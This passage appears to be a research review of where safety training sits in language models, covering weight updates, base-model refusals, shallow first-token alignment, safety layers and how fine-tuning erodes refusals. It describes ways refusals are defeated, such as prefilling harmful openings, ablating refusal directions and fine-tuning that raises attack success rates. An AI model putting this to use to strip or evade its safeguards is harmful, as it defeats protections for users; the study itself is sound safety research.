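A simpler reason for the useful and harmful updates to overlap is that both runs began from the same finished model. When a network trains on an example, the change to a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input. The error signal passes back through the later layers before it reaches the matrix, so those layers help determine the update's output directions. Two runs that start with identical later layers will probably have similar output directions even if their data have nothing in common. The alignment update began from the base model instead, and its developer used far more data and a different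 training recipe.

A third run on another harmless subject, such as poetry, would help settle this. If the mathematics and poetry updates overlapped as much as the mathematics and harmful ones, the overlap would be weak evidence about safety. However, the common starting point cannot explain the result for the safety-tuned models, because their safety update began from the base model and their useful update from the safety-tuned model. That result is better evidence for a general learning subspace, although it comes from the models whose safety training was weak.

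The measure also does not capture what an update does within a subspace. Reversing the sign of an update leaves the overlap unchanged, so two updates can have an overlap of 1 and still push the model in opposite directions. Large overlap makes it hard to block one update without blocking the other, but it does not mean that the two have similar effects.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated all three weight experiments on a Llama-3.2 1B model they had trained for safety with DPO on 10,000 preference examples. The results were consistent with the earlier ones, so the pattern is not limited to supervised training. The repeat covered only this one small model.

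### Comparing activations

Even if updates overlap, harmful and harmless requests might still activate different parts of a model. In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore applied the overlap measure to activations. They used 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, one from BeaverTails and one from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last generated token in three models: the finished model, the model trained further on mathematics, and the model trained on the mixed data.

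If harmful prompts had a subspace of their own, the two harmful sets would overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. Sometimes they did, but in other cases a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics prompts. The overlap varied more with the model than with the content of the prompts. The findings held for activations at earlier tokens and when the researchers replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless requests that models sometimes refuse by mistake.

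This result is compatible with the clear separation between safe and unsafe inputs that Jain and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Jain and colleagues compared the centres of the two clusters. The overlap measure compares the main directions in each set of activations, and a single distinctive direction has little influence on it. For example, if harmful and harmless prompts each use 50 main directions and share 49 of them, the overlap is 49/50, or 0.98. It is that high even when the remaining direction separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly and determines whether the model refuses.

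Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist and that adding or removing one can strongly affect refusals in a given model at a given layer. They object to the stronger assumption that safety has its own stable subspace, which survives further training and which developers can edit without affecting anything else. Their evidence against this assumption is better, because three of the four experiments directly compare weight updates. They limit their claim to linear subspaces, and none of these tests would detect a more complicated boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

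### The effect of the training method

How far safety overlaps with the rest of the model may depend partly on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for safety training. For each weight matrix, it measured the greatest similarity between the main directions of the safety update and those of the model's existing weights. This was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA models also became safer while keeping their general abilities.

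Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their own training runs, so some of the entanglement they found could come from that choice. The LoRA study's comparison is indirect because it did not measure overlap with later updates, and later training might still need a direction that the existing weights hardly use.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) directly challenges the claim that defences based on subspaces must sacrifice usefulness. It describes GuardSpace, which protects a safety-sensitive subspace during fine-tuning. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics, GuardSpace reduced the average harmfulness score from 14.4 to 3.6 per cent compared with the best previous defence, and raised accuracy from 26 to 28 per cent. Projecting onto the strongest alignment directions may therefore fail because they are the wrong directions to protect, even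 if no subspace serves safety alone.

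## How much safety training changes and what the base model already had

A base model may already have much of what refusal requires. Its training text includes people declining requests, and it may represent a request as harmful without refusing it. If so, safety training only has to make refusal more common rather than build it from scratch, and a small update might be enough.

The three positions imply different patterns in the update. If training creates a small set of safety weights, most other weights might stay the same. Wei and colleagues don't claim this, since they studied only the finished model, but readers could easily infer it from their results. The transformation that Jain and colleagues describe should appear as a few strong components of the update, however many weights it changes. Yang and colleagues would expect nearly every weight to shift slightly, in line with their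 finding that neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. This training left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. For the open model Tulu 3, DPO left 81 per cent of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version and 95 per cent in the 70-billion-weight version. The developers had trained these models on general preferences or mathematics, not on safety alone, so the figures are only indirect evidence about safety training.

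The figures also depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 96 to 72 per cent in one model and from 81 to 52 per cent in another. Their appendix lists a further model with 53 per cent of its weights unchanged even at the 0.00001 tolerance. The paper's headline estimate that reinforcement learning updates 5 to 30 per cent of the weights is therefore too low for some models, though the contrast with supervised training is still large.

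The changed weights were scattered across nearly all the matrices, and the updates had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the highest possible rank. An update can have a high rank even if it changes few weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues' finding on rank is not good evidence against a small transformation. They count weak pieces of an update as well as strong ones, and random rounding errors alone would give almost any update full rank. A few strong pieces can still produce most of an update's effect, which is consistent with Perin and colleagues making a base model refuse with the six strongest pieces of each matrix's update.

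Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. With DPO, 94 per cent of the weights ended up with the same values as in full training, and the average score on a set of reasoning tests was slightly higher, at 41.9 instead of 40.3. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but this is 200 times the peak learning rate, so it could miss much of what training changed. The experiment shows that training the unfrozen weights is enough to learn the task, but not that a different set of the same size would fail.

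The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training text than on the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. In one model, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same after supervised training on its own successful answers, while in another, under 8 per cent did after DPO on text unlike its own. Training on refusals written by people might therefore change far more weights than training on refusals sampled from the model, even if both produced the same behaviour.

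### Whether rounding explains the sparsity

Most developers run their models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide a small update. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, estimate that a weight must move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. With steps of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, this takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

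Miahi and Belilovsky found that, in five models with up to 7 billion weights, about 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent had the same rounded value afterwards. Rounding therefore made the update look sparse. Supervised training usually takes larger steps, which probably partly explains why its updates look less sparse than those of reinforcement learning.

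Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by repeating their training in a more precise 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. A model can evidently learn the same behaviour whether or not most of its weights stay unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding hides small updates but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because training software keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised training. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle block, 55 to 60 per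 cent of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards certain weights.

Rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because small weights need smaller updates to change visibly, and the same weights are small at the start of every run. Updates to the same weights also don't necessarily serve the same function. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that independent runs on the same task move the weights in unrelated directions, and that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. A count of changed weights is therefore weak evidence about where a behaviour is located.

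The size of the weight change also doesn't reliably predict its effects. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much a network would forget after learning a new task. The shift in its output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent.

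### Refusals in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B. The base models refused 48 per cent on average, and their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both the base and chat models refused 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The researchers counted refusal phrases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

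Other base models refuse less often, and the prompt greatly affects how often they refuse. One of the researchers tested Pythia 12B, an older model whose training data is known, and found that it refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. When the prompt introduced a polite and helpful AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming to be unable to comply. This makes sense because a base model continues documents, and a polite assistant in a document would probably decline.

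In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) instead measured the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst harmfulness grade. This share was 69 per cent for the Llama-2-7B base model and 85 per cent for the Gemma-7B base model, compared with 0 and 2 per cent for their chat versions. The base models did not necessarily refuse the other requests, because their answers could also be nonsense or only partly harmful.

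Kissane and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in base and chat models to test whether both refuse in the same way. They subtracted each model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding either direction to the base models' activations made them refuse over 88 per cent of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two models, chat training appears to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created.

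In Llama 1, by contrast, the base model gave short, blunt refusals or said that it didn't understand, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction worked in the chat version but not in the base model. Chat training may have replaced more of the original mechanism in this case, although Llama 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request.

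These results suggest that base models represent some difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though Jain and colleagues found no separate clusters in the Llama-2 base model. The average activations for the two groups can differ along one direction even when the individual activations overlap. Safety training could then increase this difference until the rest of the network can use it reliably.

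### Safety data in pretraining

Some base models were trained on material that developers would once have saved for later training. Qwen2's developers added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to its pretraining data, and readers of Kissane and colleagues' post suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may also contain its refusals. But Llama 1's data predates that release, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ordinary text must be able to teach some refusal.

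The experiments with base models don't support the idea that refusals learned in pretraining are harder to undo than those learned in a short final stage. Removing one direction stopped refusals in the two newer models, whose data probably contained more safety-related text, but not in Llama 1. However, the models differ in size, age and ability, and removing a direction is a different test from training a model further. A fair comparison would be to pretrain two copies of one model, one with safety data and one without, give both the same safety training, and measure how quickly fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their refusals.

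### Comparing models with crosscoders

Looking for a refusal direction can only find a difference that the researcher already has in mind. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches more widely. It is a small network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. For a text x,

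base activation ≈ f₁(x)b₁ + f₂(x)b₂ + … + constant

chat activation ≈ f₁(x)c₁ + f₂(x)c₂ + … + constant

The number fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on that text and is the same for both models. The vectors bⱼ and cⱼ are the feature's contributions to each model's activation. Training makes the two approximations as accurate as possible while keeping most features at zero for any given text.

A feature that only the chat model uses should have a base vector of length zero. The usual score for this is

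½ × (1 + (length of c − length of b) / (the longer of the two))

If both vectors have length 2, the score is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If c has length 2 and b has length 0, the score is 1 and the feature looks new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original method of training crosscoders made many features shared by the base and chat models look new to the chat model. The method penalised each active feature by its strength times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. If a feature contributed only a little to the base model, training could reduce the total loss by setting its base vector to zero, even though the base model still used the concept.

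The penalty is also the same whether a concept shared by both models is represented as one feature or split into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and vectors of length 1 in both models. One shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and the two separate features add (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

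They corrected this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising the length of the vectors. Under this limit, a concept split into two features takes up two places, while a shared feature takes up only one. They also checked each supposedly new feature by measuring how much it helped reconstruct the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 features that looked unique to the chat model. Most of these failed the check, while most of those from the corrected method passed.

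Several of the remaining features were related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to statements that stereotype a group of people. Others responded to false claims by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. This variety fits Pan and colleagues' evidence that refusal training adds several detectors alongside a general signal. About 40 per cent of the features unique to the chat model were active mainly at template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

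To test whether the features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added chat features to them and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-scoring features closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. The whole dictionary closed 78 per cent over those nine tokens but only 59 per cent over full answers, so much of what chat training changed is missing from the dictionary.

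A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that is now active in different situations. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family, the refusal direction from the chat version already worked in the base model. Some of the apparently new refusal features may likewise be older ones that training reused.

### The claim that alignment is superficial

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Li and Kim adapted for safety, came from LIMA, a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the fine-tuned model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues took the success of so little training as support for the hypothesis.

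In another 2023 study, Lin and colleagues compared the token probabilities of base and aligned models. According to Qi and colleagues, the differences shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues therefore questioned whether fine-tuning was necessary, since a few examples in the prompt might achieve nearly the same result.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. A handful of examples taught the models the style of a good answer, but their performance in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more examples. With suitable training, the models also became better at using knowledge absent from pretraining. These findings are a serious problem for the general hypothesis, but they matter less for Li and Kim's version, because a model can learn to refuse requests without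 getting better at mathematics.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague word "superficial" with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that makes a pretrained model perform well at a task. For mathematics, translation and instruction following, models with only pretraining could need programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After later training, less than a kilobyte could be enough. By this measure, the ability was already present after pretraining, but later training made it much easier to reach, so calling that training superficial seems to understate its effect. The study did not measure refusal.

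### The first few tokens of a refusal

Qi and colleagues applied the token-by-token comparison to safety. They wrote harmful answers into the models' context and measured how differently the base and chat models predicted each next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the chat model gives to a token and q is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose that, at the start of an answer, the chat model gives probability 0.98 to a refusal word and 0.02 to an ordinary word, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is about 1.09. If the chat model's probabilities later in the answer are 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model's are 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence there is only 0.005.

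In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of the first token.

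A base model can also continue a refusal that has been started for it. When Qi and colleagues began the Llama 2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of highly harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 per cent. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85 to 1 per cent. Both models had learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety training mainly needed to teach them to start one.

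The reverse test shows that safety training had little effect on the chat model's later tokens. When an answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama 2's chat version continued with highly harmful text in 42 per cent of cases, rising to 57 per cent with the first 40 tokens.

Minder and colleagues also found this concentration in early tokens in answers to ordinary chat requests. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base model's had over three times as much effect on the output near the start of an answer as over the whole answer. Chat models may simply differ most from base models in the tokens that determine what kind of answer follows.

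The finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer is also compatible with all three positions on where safety lies in the weights, because a model uses the same layers and weights to compute every token. An update spread across the whole network could affect only the opening of an answer, and an update confined to one layer could affect every token.

### Why training stops after the opening

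Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the shallowness to what the base model can already predict. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability close to 1, training on that word barely changes the weights. The opening words are unlikely under the base model, so they produce most of the gradient.

They support this with a mathematical bound and a measurement. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its output probabilities is at most a constant times √(2ε), which approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But it levelled off at around 0.5, where ε is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any possible gradient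 size. The measurement therefore supports the general idea, but the proof applies only to more predictable text.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes more of the problem to next-token training itself, arguing that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. But changing the training examples helped a great deal, which would be unexpected if this were the main cause. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model had to learn to stop partway through. Afterwards, it continued a five-token harmful opening in only 3 per cent of cases, down from 42, and a 40-token opening in 4.5 per cent, down from 57. It also diverged much more from the base model at later tokens than it had before.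 Its ordinary answers got only slightly worse, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

Other training methods have had similar effects without relying on interrupted answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout their answers to safety-related requests, but only slightly on general requests.

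*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The effect of its safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The effect still ends early relative to the answer, but the decision no longer depends on a few stock words. How far the effect extends into the output therefore seems to depend largely on what the model is trained to write.

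A model may represent an answer as harmful and still continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to tell from these activations whether it was harmful. The difference between harmful and harmless answers was far weaker at the tokens the model had just written. Ordinary safety training had left the model able to recognise harm late in an answer, but had not made it reliably stop.

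## Which layers carry safety

Studies differ on which layers carry safety. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) places it roughly between a fifth and three fifths of the way through the network, depending on the model. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest signs of it in layers 15 to 23 of a 26-layer model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of refusals to the last layer. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that safe and unsafe inputs separate most clearly in the later blocks. Ponkshe and colleagues found no layer that separated safety from ordinary learning.

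These answers come from different measurements. Li, Yao and colleagues compared a model's vectors for different requests, Wang and colleagues compared its activations on different answers, and Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each layer's weights. In all this work, a numbered layer is a whole transformer block, including its attention and MLP. Numbering usually starts at 0, so the last of 32 layers is layer 31.

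### Where ordinary and malicious requests diverge

A model chooses the first token of its answer using the vector at the last position of the prompt. Chat models put every request into a fixed template that ends with the same token, so any difference between the vectors at that position must come from the text before it. Li, Yao and colleagues compared these vectors in pairs at every layer, according to Baek's seminar slides on their paper. Some pairs came from two ordinary requests, some from two malicious ones, and some from one of each.

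The ordinary pairs serve as a baseline, because two harmless requests also differ in topic. Suppose the average cosine similarity at some layer is 0.95 for ordinary pairs and 0.80 for mixed pairs. These are angles of 18 and 37 degrees, a gap of 19 degrees. If the model treated malicious requests as just another topic, the gap would be close to zero.

The two kinds of pair differed little in the first layers, but a clear gap opened in the middle layers of all four aligned models. The base versions of three of them didn't show this pattern, and the fourth, Phi-3, has no public base version. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that alignment training creates the safety layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the comparison with other requests and found the same pattern in every aligned model it tested, with a gap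 that widened quickly in the middle layers and then levelled off.

Because the gap stays open once it has appeared, it can show where the safety layers begin but not where they end. To find both ends, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant greater than 1 and counted how many harmless requests the model then refused. They used requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as "How to kill the process?", which aligned models sometimes refuse by mistake. They then extended the range one layer at a time. If the new layer contributes to safety, wrongful refusals should increase. If it doesn't, amplifying it should dilute the effect of the others, and wrongful refusals should decrease. The method gave these ranges:

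| Model | Safety layers | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 32 | 19–38% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 32 | 19–44% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 18 | 33–61% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 32 | 34–47% |

The ranges for Llama 3 and Phi-3 barely overlap, so even this one method does not give a single depth for all models.

The upper limits also depend on the assumption that a layer outside the range merely dilutes the effect. *SLDR* (2026), which describes a way to restore safety after fine-tuning, found that strengthening a layer can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the layer. A layer that reduces refusals when strengthened might therefore still be part of the safety mechanism, perhaps by helping the model recognise harmless requests.

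### Freezing the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned models with the safety layers frozen. The models gave harmful answers much less often than after full fine-tuning, and did about as well on the new task. This suggests that the frozen layers matter. But as with Li and Kim's frozen units, a fair test needs a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

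Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group that proposed the toxic-neuron account) ran this control on the same four models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using the published layer ranges. After training on 100 harmful examples with the safety layers frozen, the models refused between 0 and 19 per cent of harmful requests, down from at least 93 per cent. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results.

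Position did matter when there was less harmful data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five harmful examples, which nearly eliminated its refusals when no layers were frozen. Freezing the lowest 18 of its 32 layers kept the refusal rate between 91 and 96 per cent, while freezing the highest 18 left it between 16 and 24 per cent. A small amount of harmful training therefore seems to act mainly through the lower half of this model. The frozen region was much wider than layers 6 to 12, the range that Li, Yao and colleagues found in Llama 3, so the result does not single out those layers.

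### Transplanting weights from an aligned model

Another way to test depth is to copy weights from an aligned model into a matching model with less safety training and see which ones make it refuse. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data. They tested the resulting models on requests that the aligned model refused and the other model answered, so any refusal had to come from the copied weights.

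The larger of their tests used 100 harmful requests and the RealSafe pair. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. However, the two transplants differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the MLP layers have about four times as many weights as the attention layers. The MLP transplant also carried over the aligned model's mistakes, so the hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests.

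Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 did best, which agrees well with the range Li, Yao and colleagues found. Zong and colleagues also built up a transplant one group at a time, always adding the most useful remaining group, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six combinations of model pair and test set.

The agreement is less impressive than this record suggests. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and each of the other groups produced between 4 and 8. In the Llama pair, no single group produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. In two of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 tied with other groups on refusals and won only on a tie-break, which counted safe answers other than refusals. When Zong and colleagues copied half of the RealSafe model at a time, including both attention and MLP weights,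 the upper half produced 44 refusals and the lower half, which contains layers 8 to 11, produced 24. The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern on two of three test sets.

The groups also interacted. Adding them one at a time raised the number of refusals from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, but adding the last group lowered it to 61, which would not happen if each group contributed a fixed amount of safety. A layer trained alongside other aligned layers may behave differently when its neighbours come from another model, so transplanting a few layers can underestimate what they contribute in the aligned model. The results suggest that the middle layers are the best single place to start, but most of the refusals required weights from many depths.

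### Safe and unsafe answers in a sparse autoencoder

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, describe activations in terms of features, but for one model at a time. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples of safe and unsafe answers, recorded the features in each of its 26 layers and plotted the two groups in two dimensions. The groups showed little separation in layers 0 to 6, began to separate in layers 7 to 14, were almost completely separate in layers 15 to 23 and became less separate in the last two.

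Wang and colleagues compared answers, whereas Li, Yao and colleagues compared requests. An answer that explains how to smuggle drugs differs from a refusal in subject, tone and intent, and a model can represent these differences without using them to determine whether it refuses. Wang and colleagues also started from the base version of Gemma, which had received no safety training. The separation in layers 15 to 23 therefore shows where a pretrained model represents the difference between safe and unsafe text, not where safety training changes the model.

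They then trained the model to be safe, using LoRA. They chose the features that differed most between safe and unsafe answers in a given layer and started the LoRA update from the output directions of those features. A language model judged the results:

| Layers used | Safe answers | Highly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 95.4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 2.6% |
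| all 26 | 92.4% | 6.2% |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as support for the middle-deep layers, but layer 5 did as well as layer 15 on safe answers, even though it is in the region where the two groups hardly separated. The starting directions mattered more than the layer. Ordinary LoRA with the same number of trainable weights reached 87.6 per cent, and choosing the directions raised this by about 9 percentage points, while the three single layers differed by less than 1 point.

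Using four spread-out layers worked better than using all 26, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from layers with no safety information. They may be right, but training all 26 also changes more of the network, which could hurt the result in other ways. Comparing four layers from the bottom of the network with four from the middle would separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, multiplying the activations of 50 safety features in layer 15 by 2.5 reduced the toxicity of the model's answers from 0.42 to 0.28. These features clearly affect behaviour, but without the same experiment at other depths, the result doesn't show that layer 15 matters more than other layers.

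### Sensitivity in the last layers

Guo and colleagues asked why a little fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals so much. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained by their developers. They trained one version of each model on 256 more safety examples and another on about 10,000, using refusals written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and measured what had changed.

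Their main tool was Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs change when its weights move. For a weight matrix, let g be the gradient of log π(y | x), where x is a harmful request and y is its approved refusal. Their estimate of the Fisher matrix is

F = average of g gᵀ

over 100 requests. Its eigenvalues give the sensitivity along perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Moving the weights a small distance α along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the output probabilities by about ½λα², measured as a KL divergence. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

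Suppose a matrix has two weights and the gradients for two requests are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then

```
F = ½ ( | 4  2 | + |  4  −2 | ) = | 4  0 |
        | 2  1 |   | −2   1 |     | 0  1 |
```

The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the top direction accounts for 80 per cent of their total. Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes the outputs by about 0.02, while moving the second by the same amount changes them by 0.005.

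In the original Llama model, the top direction's average share of the 64 largest eigenvalues was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for correct answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. The contrast was greatest near the end of the network, with shares of 0.718 and 0.223 in layer 30. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on fewer directions than ordinary knowledge does. However, the average shares of the top five directions combined were closer, at 0.657 and 0.516, and the estimated number of important directions was 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

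Some of this concentration may arise because refusals are repetitive rather than because they concern safety. Labunets showed that refusals with the same opening word push the final activation in the same direction, which would also make their gradients similar. Answers to science questions have less in common, so a better control would be a harmless task with equally repetitive answers, such as always replying with the same polite phrase.

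The extra safety training made refusals much less sensitive to changes in the weights, with sharpness falling about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then partly reversed this in the last layer, where sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers. For science questions, the rise in the last layer was only about 1.2-fold.

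Some of the general fall in sharpness is to be expected from the method. The gradient of log π(y | x) shrinks as the model becomes more certain of y, and the 100 test requests came from the same data as the safety training. A model trained to give exactly these refusals will have small gradients on them and therefore a small Fisher matrix. When fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the gradients should grow again. This doesn't explain why they grew only near the end of the network, so the late location is the more informative result. But that location shows where the weights most strongly affect refusals after fine-tuning, which may not be where fine-tuning caused the damage.

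### Refusals after 100 harmless examples

The behavioural effect was large. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples from Alpaca and tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
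|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Training on Dolly instead of Alpaca gave rates between 64.5 and 79.6 per cent after 100 examples. The rate rose from 0 to 67 per cent in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO, so the effect isn't specific to supervised safety training.

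Some earlier researchers blamed the loss of safety on a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. One selection method reduced the attack success rate of the Llama model with 256 safety examples from 83 to 54 per cent, and another to 62 per cent. Conflicting examples evidently make the problem worse, but most of it remains without them.

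Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Qwen model with 10,000 safety examples dropped from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent on MMLU, while the corresponding Llama model dropped from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so Llama lost about two fifths of its margin over chance. Its safety declined more than its general ability, but the fine-tuning also affected a good deal besides refusals.

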